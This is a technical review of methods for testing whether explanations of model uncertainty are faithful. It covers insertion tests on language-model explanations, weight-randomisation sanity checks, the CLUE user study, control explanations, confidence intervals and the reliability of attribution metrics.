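Suppose the explanations mention 60 percent of the influential inserted words and 20 percent of the others. The correlation is 0.41 if the two kinds of word are equally common, but 0.12 if only 1.4 percent of the inserted words are influential, as happened for one model on the task of spotting violations of common sense. The explanations are equally informative in both cases, so the difference between the HealthVer and DRUID scores could partly reflect how often random words change the entropy on each dataset.

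Siegel and colleagues propose a replacement called F-AUROC. The tester asks for explanations of several lengths, plots $h$ against $f$ for each length and takes the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones, and it does not depend on $k$. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. To use this measure for uncertainty, a tester would have to decide how large a change in entropy counts as influential.

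Random insertions can also make sentences strange, which may itself raise the entropy, much as an unnatural replacement value does in a removal test. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues kept only the 20 percent of insertions that a language model rated most sensible. In 2025 they kept only the top 5 percent, because many of the top 20 percent were still highly unnatural. Sun and colleagues instead scored all 12 insertions per claim.

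### The right words with the wrong relation

Mentioning a word is a crude sign that an explanation presents it as important. An explanation might use "seldom" in place of "rarely" and get no credit, or get credit for "large" only because it quotes the phrase "large trial". The test also doesn't measure the direction of the effect. In the invented example, "rarely" makes the model more certain, but an explanation that listed it as a cause of the uncertainty would get full credit.

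The same problem affects the relations between phrases, which are the main content of these explanations. Sun and colleagues checked 150 phrase pairs by hand and found that GPT-4o had mislabelled 21. It often called agreeing phrases unrelated when one of them was incomplete, such as "D" for "vitamin D". Thirteen of the mislabelled pairs appeared in the final explanations. Claims with such errors averaged 0.020, compared with 0.033 for all claims, so the errors may affect the score indirectly. But an explanation that kept the same words but changed every agreement to a conflict would get the same score.

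Inserting single words also cannot test whether a conflict between passages causes the uncertainty. A tester could check this by running the model with each passage alone. Suppose the entropy is 0.2 bits with either passage alone and 1.2 bits with both. The combination then causes the uncertainty, and an explanation that attributes it to a conflict is plausible. If the entropy is already 1.1 bits with the first passage alone, the conflict explains little of the uncertainty.

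*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests explanations of a model's answers. It uses a language model to make realistic edits to whole concepts in a question, then checks whether the explanations mention the concepts that affect the answer. On one medical question, the explanations of both models tested often omitted the patient's mental state on arrival, although it had a relatively large effect. A tester could extend this to explanations of uncertainty by measuring entropy after the same edits. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tests claims about the kind of uncertainty. Its method attributes a model's uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both, and the test then clarifies the question. Uncertainty fell most where the method had attributed it to ambiguity and least where the method had attributed it to a knowledge gap. This supports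 the attributions on average, though clarification also reduced uncertainty somewhat in the knowledge-gap cases.

A model's uncertainty can also come from outside the supplied text. Its stored knowledge may contradict both passages, even when the passages agree. The span-guided method covers only relations within the input, so it cannot identify this cause. The thesis that includes this study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, recommends that future explanations also state whether and how the model's stored knowledge contributed to its uncertainty.

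### Measuring which words drive the entropy

Word-level uncertainty attributions could serve as an independent check on written explanations. If an attribution shows that the entropy depends mainly on the second passage, an explanation that discusses only the first is suspect. But the attribution must first pass a faithfulness test of its own.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score each input token (a word or part of a word) by its effect on the sharpness of the model's next-word distribution. A language model computes its raw word scores from a final list of numbers, or vector. Making this vector longer without changing its direction multiplies all the scores by the same factor $\beta$, which concentrates the probability on fewer words. If $V(\beta)$ is the variance of the normalised scores under the model's distribution, the entropy changes by

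$$\frac{dH}{d\beta}=-\beta V(\beta).$$

The method, called Temperature Scope, scores a token by how strongly a small change to it affects the vector's length. If the vector's direction stays fixed, these scores rank tokens in the same order as their effects on the entropy. But changing a token can also change the direction, and the method leaves out that part of the effect.

Liu and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zeros. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on LAMBADA, a task of predicting the last word of a passage, Temperature Scope scored −1.55, gradient × input −1.39 and random tokens −0.29, where lower is better. This score measures the fall in the log-probability of the correct word, so it is good evidence that the tokens matter for the prediction but only indirect evidence that they control the uncertainty. Recording the entropy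 after the same replacements would test that control directly.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) adapts an existing method to search for a small set of tokens that change the next-token entropy when masked. That entropy is closer to the quantity a written explanation should account for. The paper uses the tokens to decide where to alter a question, then detects ambiguity from how much the sampled answers change.

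*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) attributes uncertainty to ambiguous phrases in the input. In "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", both "tallest building" and "the city" could need clarification. One language model finds such phrases, a second writes possible clarifications, a third answers the clarified questions and a fourth groups answers with the same meaning. A phrase's score is its Shapley value for the reduction in entropy from clarification. Unlike inserting one clarification at a time, this accounts for phrases whose meanings depend on each other.

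A language model played the user in a test of whether the scores help people clarify questions. Feedback on specific phrases reduced the average entropy by 0.039 and took 5.5 word edits. Three other methods gave only a single uncertainty number for the whole question. The best of them reduced the entropy by 0.033 with 6.5 edits, while the other two raised it by 0.008 and 0.063. The result is weak evidence that the phrase scores are correct, because the best of these three methods achieved most of the reduction without indicating which phrase to clarify. A more direct test would be to clarify a high-scoring phrase in some questions and a low-scoring one in others.

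The entropy that the scores explain may also differ from the entropy of the model's answers to the original question. To keep the calculations consistent, Lee and colleagues average the answers to the clarified questions and use this average as the distribution for the original question. Suppose a model always assumes that "the city" means New York. It gives the same answer every time, so its entropy on the original question is zero. But if the clarifications name New York and Chicago, the averaged answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and the method attributes that bit to "the city". This correctly identifies an ambiguity in the question, but the model was never unsure about it.

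## What visual inspection and user studies show

Papers on uncertainty attribution usually print a few example maps beside their scores and discuss whether the maps look sensible. Before reporting blurring scores for UA-Backprop, Wang and colleagues compared the epistemic maps of eight methods side by side. They said that a "3" should have a shorter tail, and a "9" should have a hollow circle and a straight vertical line. The map for a dog should show the face, and the map for a spider should show the small dark body. They found that the raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps were noisy and ambiguous, FullGrad overemphasised large central regions, CLUE marked many boundaries, and the two versions of integrated gradients scattered their scores across the image.

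### What a viewer's expectation measures

This comparison measures plausibility, because the expectations come from looking at the digit, not from running the ensemble. If the ensemble is unsure about the "3" because the stroke is thick, a map that correctly marks the thickness looks worse than one that marks the tail.

The comparison also favours UA-Backprop, which Wang and colleagues designed partly to avoid vanishing gradients. They blame vanishing gradients for scattered maps that viewers cannot understand, so UA-Backprop has an advantage when viewers penalise scatter. Their blurring test does not support penalising scatter. On house numbers, with up to 5 percent of the pixels blurred, ordinary integrated gradients did better than UA-Backprop, with an area of 0.298 against 0.407 (lower is better). Visual inspection and the test do agree on CLUE for colour photographs, where its maps look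 poor and it also scores poorly.

Hand-picking examples weakens the evidence further. If a method produces a convincing map for one image in ten, an author with a thousand images can still fill a figure with convincing maps. This need not be dishonest, since a figure is easiest to follow when the reader can see why an image is difficult, as with a digit that has a long tail or an open loop. A faithful map would be most informative when the model is unsure for a reason no person would think of, but such inputs make poor examples. Selecting images at random before computing any maps avoids the problem. It also helps to show failures, as Antorán and colleagues did when they printed five counterfactuals for each of eleven uncertain digits and pointed out two that had not lowered the uncertainty much.

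The way a map is drawn also affects what readers see. Antorán and colleagues multiply each pixel's change by its own absolute value to keep the autoencoder's small errors from showing. A change of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a change of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so the larger change looks 81 times as strong as the smaller one instead of 9 times. The picture is cleaner, but the counterfactual still contains all the small changes.

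A tidy map may also do little more than trace the edges in an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared explanations of predictions with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Some of the explanations looked very similar to the detector's output, and the edges often fell on features that seemed relevant to the predicted class.

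A network with a single convolutional layer illustrates why a gradient map can resemble the edges in an image. Each unit applies the same 3-by-3 filter to a different patch of the image and is either on or off. The slope of the output with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around that pixel are on. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so the slope is the same everywhere. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the slope changes and the edge appears in the map. This happens even if the filter's weights are random.

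Wang and colleagues note that their aleatoric maps tend to give high scores to object boundaries. These scores may be correct, since a digit's outline is often what makes it ambiguous. But a viewer cannot tell by looking whether the map reflects the ensemble's uncertainty or just the outline.

### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this. An edge detector draws the same map whatever the model has learned, whereas a map that depends on the model should change when its weights do. The test has four steps:

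1. Explain the trained model's output for one input.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and explain the same input again.
3. Continue down the network one layer at a time, leaving the earlier layers random, until no trained weights remain.
4. After each replacement, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They measured similarity with rank correlations, with and without the signs of the scores, and with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. They used a large photo classifier and smaller networks for digits and clothing.

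The maps from raw gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation and produces crisp images, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. The correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, but that of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

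The input causes much of this lasting resemblance. Gradient × input gives a black pixel a score of zero whatever the network has learned. Suppose a fifth of a digit's pixels are white, the rest are black, and the gradients are independent and normally distributed. The absolute scores in two unrelated networks' maps then have a correlation of 0.58, because both maps are zero on the same background. The signed scores have a correlation of zero.

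Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the predicted class. An analyst who saw only that picture could easily conclude that the network had learned to recognise digits.

### What later work corrected

Later researchers kept the principle that an explanation should depend on the model but found several problems with the test, including how it treats the signs of scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which integrated gradients pass if the tester keeps the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to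 random weights.

A sound method can also fail the test because of the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map of the digit may be reasonable for both a trained network and a random one. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ between networks. In one, a network classified whether a rectangle, a circle or neither had been added to the image, while another network classified the digit. Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object for each network, and both maps looked different from the random network's map, so the method passed. The raw gradient also passed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

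Binder and colleagues found that noise improves the score. Part of SSIM is the ratio

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have an expected covariance of zero, so the ratio is close to zero and the method that drew them gets nearly the best possible score. Raw gradients are noisy, which helps them in this test.

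Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising from the top leaves much of the model in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can respond to it, whether trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly alter the output. These effects help explain why two tests ranked the methods differently. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient-based methods under weight randomisation. They did clearly better when Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred copies and measured the prediction.

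Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The smooth version averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises from the bottom of the network upward. On one photograph classifier, the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and computes

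$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of a map's scores. A positive value means that the map became more disordered. None of the ten methods did best on all four combinations of network and data.

Doubts about the test remain after the repairs. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM scored at or near zero on the original test and both repaired versions for every network, and concludes that these measures do not suit Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, because an uninformative method can pass them. Some failures are also misleading, so testers need to examine a failed result more closely before rejecting the method.

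### Applying the test to uncertainty

Published studies that apply the weight randomisation test to explanations of predictive uncertainty are hard to find. Schiller and colleagues list the measures that earlier papers used for uncertainty attributions. The list includes removal tests, blurring, stability under small changes to the input and detection of shifted features, but not weight randomisation.

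Two papers come close to testing explanations of uncertainty, but they test the uncertainty of an explanation instead. In the test from *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024), the spread of a set of explanations should grow as the weights are randomized. *REPEAT* (2024) applies Hedström and colleagues' efficient version of the randomization test to uncertainty estimates for importance scores. In the covariance method of Bley and colleagues, the variance of the explanations across an ensemble is also the diagonal attribution of $s^2$. But even if this variance grows when the weights are randomized, its pattern over the pixels may not depend on what the ensemble learned.

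A tester would run the test on an uncertainty attribution by randomising every member of the ensemble and explaining $u(x)$ again. The diagonal scores need care because variances are never negative. Under the same assumptions as in the digit example, gradient × input maps from two unrelated random ensembles of ten networks have a correlation of 0.78, again because of the shared background. Comparing only the white pixels reduces the correlation to zero. The tester should also record $u(x)$. If the random ensemble's uncertainty barely varies between inputs, a faithful map has scores near zero, and rescaling them to the full range of colours would make them look important.

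A map can clearly pass this test without explaining uncertainty, because a map of what matters for the prediction also changes with the weights, and such a map can be a poor guide to why the model is uncertain. For a regression network with separate outputs for the mean and the variance, the tester can randomise only the weights that lead to the variance output. A map that actually explains the mean will not change. InfoSHAP's explanation will not change either, because it comes from a separate model of the errors.

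For CLUE, the tester would randomise the classifier but keep the trained autoencoder. Any part of the difference map that remains probably comes from the autoencoder's failure to reproduce the input rather than from the classifier.

### The CLUE user study

User studies can also provide a measured test if participants predict the model's behaviour instead of rating its explanations. Antorán and colleagues ran such a study using the LSAT dataset of law students' records and the COMPAS dataset of criminal records. For each question, participants saw one person about whom the model was uncertain and another about whom it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third.

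In one COMPAS question, the uncertain case was a white man under 25 with one prior conviction who had reoffended before. The certain case was a Black man, also under 25, with no prior convictions who had not reoffended. The third person matched the certain case except that he was Hispanic.

The study had four variants, which differed only in where the certain example came from. The example was a CLUE, a counterfactual from local sensitivity (a single step against the gradient of the uncertainty), a real case that a person had matched to the uncertain one, or a certain case chosen at random. Ten machine-learning graduate students completed each variant, answering nine questions per dataset.

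To keep their own preferences out of the questions, Antorán and colleagues had a pilot participant choose the test cases and pair each with a similar uncertain case. The participant did not know that the cases came from separate certain and uncertain pools. Whoever matched real certain examples to the uncertain cases did not see the test cases. Each survey also repeated a practice question for each dataset to check attention, and the researchers discarded one set of results.

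The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The published percentages imply that the model was certain in 10 of the 18 questions.

| Source of the certain example | All questions | Model certain | Model uncertain | COMPAS | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22 | 71.00 | 96.25 | 81.11 | 83.33 |
| Chosen by a person | 62.22 | 38.00 | 92.50 | 63.33 | 61.11 |
| Random | 61.67 | 31.00 | 100.00 | 61.11 | 62.22 |
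| Local sensitivity | 52.78 | 20.90 | 92.50 | 48.89 | 56.67 |

Nearly all of CLUE's advantage comes from the questions in which the model was certain. Every test case resembled its uncertain example, so participants tended to answer "uncertain", and this was enough to do well on the eight questions in which the model was uncertain. Even the random examples led to a perfect score on those eight. CLUE helped participants recognise when a difference was large enough, or of the right kind, to make the model certain.

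The reported p-values for CLUE's advantage are $2.3\times10^{-5}$ against the human-chosen examples, $1.5\times10^{-5}$ against the random ones and $2.6\times10^{-9}$ against local sensitivity. Antorán and colleagues warn that their design may produce dependent observations, which would violate the significance tests' assumptions, but consider the p-values low enough to be confident in the difference.

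The warning matters because these values match a calculation that treats the 180 answers in each variant as independent, although each person gave 18 of them. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value against the human-chosen examples would rise to about 0.01. CLUE's advantage would probably survive, though it would still be based on only 18 questions. The claim that local sensitivity misleads people and does worse than random examples has weaker support, because the p-value for that comparison is about 0.09 even if all the answers are independent.

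#### What the answers say about fidelity and usefulness

The study scores participants' answers against the model's actual uncertainty, so it tests more than whether an explanation is plausible. A pleasing but uninformative example would not help participants predict what the model does. However, the score also depends on how well people can use the explanation, so a faithful explanation can score poorly because it is hard to read.

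An explanation can also succeed in a user study without identifying what made the model unsure. If the model is usually certain about typical people, an example that only makes a person more typical could still teach participants a useful rule. The human-chosen examples partly control for this, since they were also realistic and the model was certain about them, yet CLUE did much better. A stricter control would show participants the input after encoding and decoding, without CLUE's search.

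The results on COMPAS also conflict with the generator-based test, where local sensitivity scored slightly better than CLUE for aleatoric uncertainty. Participants answered 49 percent of the COMPAS questions correctly with local sensitivity and 81 percent with CLUE. Both results can be right, because the tests used different models and measured different things. A step along the gradient may remove real ambiguity and still produce a record so unlike any real person's that people cannot learn from it.

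On digits, the generator-based test and the user results both favour CLUE. For a smaller study, Antorán and colleagues kept only fours, sevens and nines. From the training data, they removed 520 sevens that had a dash through the stem or closely resembled sevens that did, and they removed fours with closed tops in the same way. The model then had high epistemic uncertainty on such digits. Five graduate students saw five labelled example digits and predicted the model's certainty on ten new ones with 67 percent accuracy. Five others, who also saw CLUEs for the uncertain examples, reached 88 percent. The groups were small, and because the comparison group saw no explanation, the study does not show that CLUE is better than another kind of explanation.

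Neither study measured whether explanations improve decisions. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a US Food and Drug Administration framework for medical devices, defines usefulness as an explanation's effect on task performance. Predicting when a model will be unsure could help a doctor decide when to check its output, but testing this would require doctors and real cases. The participants in the CLUE study were students, and Antorán and colleagues limited each question to one pair of examples because more were hard to follow without expertise in admissions or criminal justice.

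### Comparing maps with human annotations

Researchers can also measure human judgement by asking people to mark where they see a source of uncertainty, then comparing the marks with the explanation. Schiller and colleagues report that in 2019 Patro and colleagues compared uncertainty attributions with uncertainty maps drawn by people, and classify this as a test of coherence, which means agreement with domain knowledge or beliefs.

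Common scores include rank correlation and intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If an annotator marks 20 pixels and the map's 20 highest-scoring pixels include 10 of them, the intersection over union is 10/30, or 0.33. Lago and colleagues use it to measure plausibility, which they keep separate from fidelity. Their example explains a detector's predictions and uses the known position of a lesion in a synthetic mammogram as the reference. Knowing the lesion's exact position does not show which parts of the image the detector uses.

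When maps of a model's uncertainty are compared with human annotations, the annotators mark what would make a person hesitate. If a classifier is uncertain about a clear "7" because of a scanner speck in the corner, a faithful map would highlight the speck. Nobody would mark the speck, so the map would score zero for overlap. The comparison becomes useful once a separate test has confirmed that the speck drives the uncertainty, because low overlap is then evidence that the model is uncertain for a reason people don't share.

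### What looking at the maps is good for

Visual inspection is the quickest way to find many coding errors, such as a map that is upside down, shifted by a few pixels or identical for every input. A removal test would only give such a map a poor area score, which could equally mean that the method is bad.

Looking at the images can also expose differences that a single score doesn't capture. On MNIST, the gradient step and CLUE lowered the model's uncertainty by similar amounts, and only the pictures show that the gradient step did so with speckles. When Wang and colleagues printed epistemic, aleatoric and total maps together, the total maps looked much like the aleatoric ones. They attribute this to aleatoric uncertainty being much larger than epistemic uncertainty, which would make the total map unreliable for finding gaps in the training data.

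A map can also suggest a hypothesis. If red patches keep appearing on spectacles, a tester can use Bley and colleagues' before-and-after comparison to look for a gap in the training data.

Visual inspection can be made into a measured test if the viewer does not know which map is which. For each image, a tester could mix the trained ensemble's map with four maps from randomised ensembles and ask the viewer to pick it out. A viewer who guessed would be right on about 4 of 20 images, and would get 9 or more right only about 1 percent of the time. A viewer who cannot do better than guessing has no basis for treating the map's appearance as evidence about the trained ensemble.

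## Checking that the test itself can be trusted

A fidelity score means little unless the tester knows what a useless explanation would score on the same inputs. For example, Schiller and colleagues' removal areas of about 1.12 on the wine data may not be the failure they appear to be, because an arbitrary removal order might have raised the uncertainty further. A score can also depend more on which inputs the tester happened to draw than on the explanation.

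### Control explanations

A random ranking shows what score to expect by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used this control to study tests for explanations of predictions. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared four explanation methods with 100 random pixel orders per image and with an edge detector.

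In one version of their removal test, Tomsett and colleagues replaced the least relevant pixels first, so the network's output should barely change if the explanation is good. The edge detector got the best score, while gradient × input and SHAP did worse than the random orders. Without these controls, the results would have looked like an ordinary ranking of four methods. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this version favours maps that resemble edges, because replacing large areas of uniform colour removes little information.

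Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, measured how well common removal tests separate real explanations from random ones. They rescaled each test's scores to between 0 and 1, then calculated the distance between the average score of the real methods and the score of a random explanation. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, the distance was 0.54 for a vision transformer but only 0.22, 0.10 and 0.07 for three convolutional networks. Their own test, which uses an image generator to repaint the top-ranked regions, gave distances of 0.49 to 0.69. The distance ignores direction, so a test that gives random explanations better scores than real ones could also get a high value.

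Ranking features by an explanation of the prediction is a stricter control for an uncertainty attribution than ranking them at random. With the covariance method of Bley and colleagues, this control requires no extra model runs, because the mean of the ensemble members' explanations already explains the average prediction. If the control and the attribution get the same removal area, the test gives no evidence that the attribution is specific to uncertainty. Bley and colleagues compared nine attributions of the variance but did not include this control.

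A test might detect a random order but miss the faults of real methods. Testers can therefore include an explanation method that theory predicts will fail. Schiller and colleagues did this with LIME and sampled Shapley values, whose sampling noise enters the covariance.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) summarises such comparisons with a measure called diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which a test gives the better score to the more faithful explanation. Suppose a tester shuffles each attribution once, and the removal test gives the original the better score on 58 of 100 inputs. The 95 percent interval, about 48 to 68 percent, includes 50 percent, so the test may be no better than chance. The attribution may also be no better than its shuffled copy. To separate these possibilities, the tester can repeat the comparison on a function with a known formula, where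 the correct ranking is certain.

### Intervals for a difference between methods

Two methods' average areas are hard to compare without an interval for the difference. On the wine data, Bley and colleagues report an area of 0.396 for the covariance of LRP with the diagonal summary and 0.397 with the marginal summary. They give no intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether the diagonal summary would still have the smaller area on another 100 inputs.

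The following example uses invented numbers. A tester measures the removal areas of two methods on the same 100 inputs and subtracts one area from the other for each input. The differences have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95 percent interval for the mean difference is

$$0.02\pm1.96\times\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{100}},$$

or about 0.000 to 0.040. The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to one twice as large as the observed average.

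Subtracting the areas input by input narrows the interval because some inputs give every method a large area. If each method's areas have a standard deviation of 0.30, treating the two sets as separate samples would widen the interval to between −0.063 and 0.103. For areas with a few extreme values, a bootstrap interval is safer. The tester repeatedly draws 100 inputs with replacement and recalculates the mean difference, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results. Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 such draws.

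These intervals apply only to other inputs to the same model. Suppose the tester trains five networks, explains each network's uncertainty on 100 inputs, and gets mean differences of 0.05, 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. Pooling all 500 inputs gives an interval of about 0.011 to 0.029, which excludes zero, but an interval calculated from the five means runs from −0.013 to 0.053. A claim about the method in general should use the second interval, because the advantage varied between networks and reversed in one.

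### Eight scores for the same explanations

In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues published the most systematic check so far of tests for uncertainty attributions. They trained small networks on Wine Quality and MNIST with five-fold cross-validation and explained 100 random test inputs in each fold. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and Monte Carlo dropconnect, the variant that switches off random weights in the last layer. All the attributions were diagonal scores from the covariance method.

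They calculated eight scores for each combination of uncertainty method and explanation method. One was the removal area, and another was complexity, which is the entropy of the attribution after rescaling its values to sum to 1. Complexity is low when a few features have most of the total, and its maximum with eleven features is $\ln 11$, or 2.398.

Repeatability is the average similarity between an attribution and versions of it recalculated for the same input with different random seeds. Schiller and colleagues measured similarity by rank correlation and by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of attribution values, so repeatability accounts for two of the eight scores.

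Relative input stability compares the change in the attribution with the change in the input. If $a(x)$ is the list of attribution scores, it is

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert (a(x')-a(x))/a(x)\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert (x'-x)/x\rVert,\ \epsilon\big)},$$

where the divisions inside the norms are feature by feature and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The altered inputs $x'$ come from 50 small random changes, but Schiller and colleagues kept only those that changed the predictive variance by less than 0.05. If a 1 percent change in the input changes the attribution by 20 percent, the ratio is 20. Lower values count as better.

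Relative rank improvement measures whether a feature rises in the ranking after the tester gives it an extreme value. If feature $i$ has rank $r_i$ before the change and $r_i'$ after it, the score is

$$\frac{r_i-r_i'}{r_i}.$$

A feature that rises from tenth place to first scores 0.9. For the wine data, Schiller and colleagues set each feature in turn to four standard deviations above its mean and averaged the results. For MNIST, they inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image.

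The last two scores are rank and cosine versions of uncertainty conveyance similarity, which compares the attribution with an approximation calculated by formula. "Conveyance" is the paper's term for how reliably uncertainty carries over into the attribution. Relative rank improvement also measures it.

The table shows the results for dropout on Wine Quality.

| Score | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
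|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal area (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Complexity (lower is sparser) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
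| Conveyance similarity, rank | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |

Rank repeatability immediately identifies the two unsuitable methods, but the removal area of sampled Shapley values is only about 9 percent worse than that of LRP. A reader who saw only the removal areas might conclude that sampled Shapley values are a slightly weaker alternative to LRP.

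The Shapley result can also serve as the random baseline that the study lacks. When repeated rankings of the same input are uncorrelated, no feature tends to rank above any other, so Shapley's area of 1.219 should be close to that of a random order. Measured against this baseline, LRP and the gradient-based methods do better than chance on the removal test, but only by about 0.1.

The cosine version of repeatability hardly separates the methods, and the complexity scores suggest why. Sampled Shapley values have nearly the maximum complexity, so their eleven scores must be nearly equal, and two lists of nearly equal positive numbers always have a high cosine. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5.

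Sampled Shapley values also get the best relative input stability with both dropout and dropconnect. An attribution that gave every feature the same score on every input would get a perfect 0. Sparse attributions are at a disadvantage, because a tiny change in a score near zero is a large relative change. Flat scores can't fully explain the Shapley result, since LIME's scores are nearly as flat and its result is the worst. Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme inputs cause the high averages on this measure, and they advise against using the average.

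With eleven features, the average relative rank improvement can't be above 0.73 or below −2.02, and unrelated random rankings average −0.65. The three best methods are therefore almost at the maximum, and sampled Shapley values are near chance. LIME is almost at the minimum, so the altered feature must have dropped to last place nearly every time, which random sampling noise would not cause so consistently.

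The high scores are less impressive than they look. For gradient × input, a feature's diagonal score is its squared value multiplied by the variance of its slope across the ensemble. In standardised data, moving a feature from 1 to 4 multiplies this score by 16 if the variance stays the same. The formula can therefore move the feature up the ranking even if the model's predictive uncertainty doesn't rise. A tester should measure that uncertainty before and after the change, and count only the cases in which it rose.

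On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues left out both LIME and sampled Shapley values because of the computation they require. The scores distinguished the remaining methods less well on this dataset. Rank repeatability was 1.000 for every method, relative input stability was close to zero, and relative rank improvement was negative throughout. They could not tell whether the attributions really were that stable or the measures were too insensitive for images. The negative rank improvements do not necessarily mean that the methods did worse than chance, because the chance level for this score is below zero.

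### Comparing a method with its own approximation

Uncertainty conveyance similarity raises the question of circularity, because the same explanation method produces both sides of the comparison. Let $e_i$ be the score that the method gives feature $i$ when explaining the prediction, and $h_j$ the activity of hidden unit $j$. If dropout with rate $p$ has an approximately linear effect on the explanation, the variance of $e_i$ over many dropout masks is

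$$a_i^{\text{lin}}=p(1-p)\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial h_j}\right)^2h_j^2 .$$

Suppose two hidden units have activities 2 and 1, their slopes for a feature are 0.5 and 3, and $p$ is 0.1. The approximate attribution is $0.09\,(0.25\cdot4+9\cdot1)=0.9$. The final score is the similarity between these calculated variances and those observed over actual dropout masks.

A high similarity doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful. Suppose a programming error swaps the scores for alcohol and acidity in every explanation. The observed and calculated variances then contain the same swap, so the similarity doesn't change, even though the scores are assigned to the wrong features. A removal test might catch this error because it runs the model on altered inputs.

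The comparison is still useful as a check on the calculation. A low similarity can mean that the tester used too few dropout masks, that the explanation method adds its own noise, or that the effect of dropout is far from linear. Schiller and colleagues suspect the last cause in some of their dropout results, because large activities make the linear approximation unreliable. In that case the attribution may be fine despite the low similarity.

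The method's near-perfect scores with dropconnect also have a technical explanation. On the wine data, the rank version was 0.976 to 0.983 for LRP and the gradient-based methods. Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the final layer, a difference from dropout that they mention as a possible reason for its higher scores. With a linear output layer, gradient × input is an exactly linear function of that layer's weights, so the approximation has no error and only the limited number of random masks can keep the similarity below 1.

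For the two unsuitable methods, the rank similarities of 0.041 and 0.156 also depend on the methods' low repeatability, because a ranking that changes at random from run to run can't match any fixed ranking, however good the approximation is.

### Reliability checks

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychological testing, which distinguishes validity from reliability. A valid test measures what it is meant to, and a reliable one gives consistent results. Validity is hard to establish without knowing the correct explanation, but reliability can be checked with only repeated measurements. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which applies the same checks to newer metrics, notes that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a test that scored each heat map by its number of red pixels would be perfectly reliable but measure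 nothing about the model.

Schiller and colleagues used two main checks for each of their scores. Agreement between methods, which Tomsett and colleagues call inter-method reliability, is high when the same inputs get good scores whichever explanation method the tester uses. Ranking consistency is high when the methods finish in the same order on every input. The two can differ completely, as these invented removal areas show:

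| Input | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
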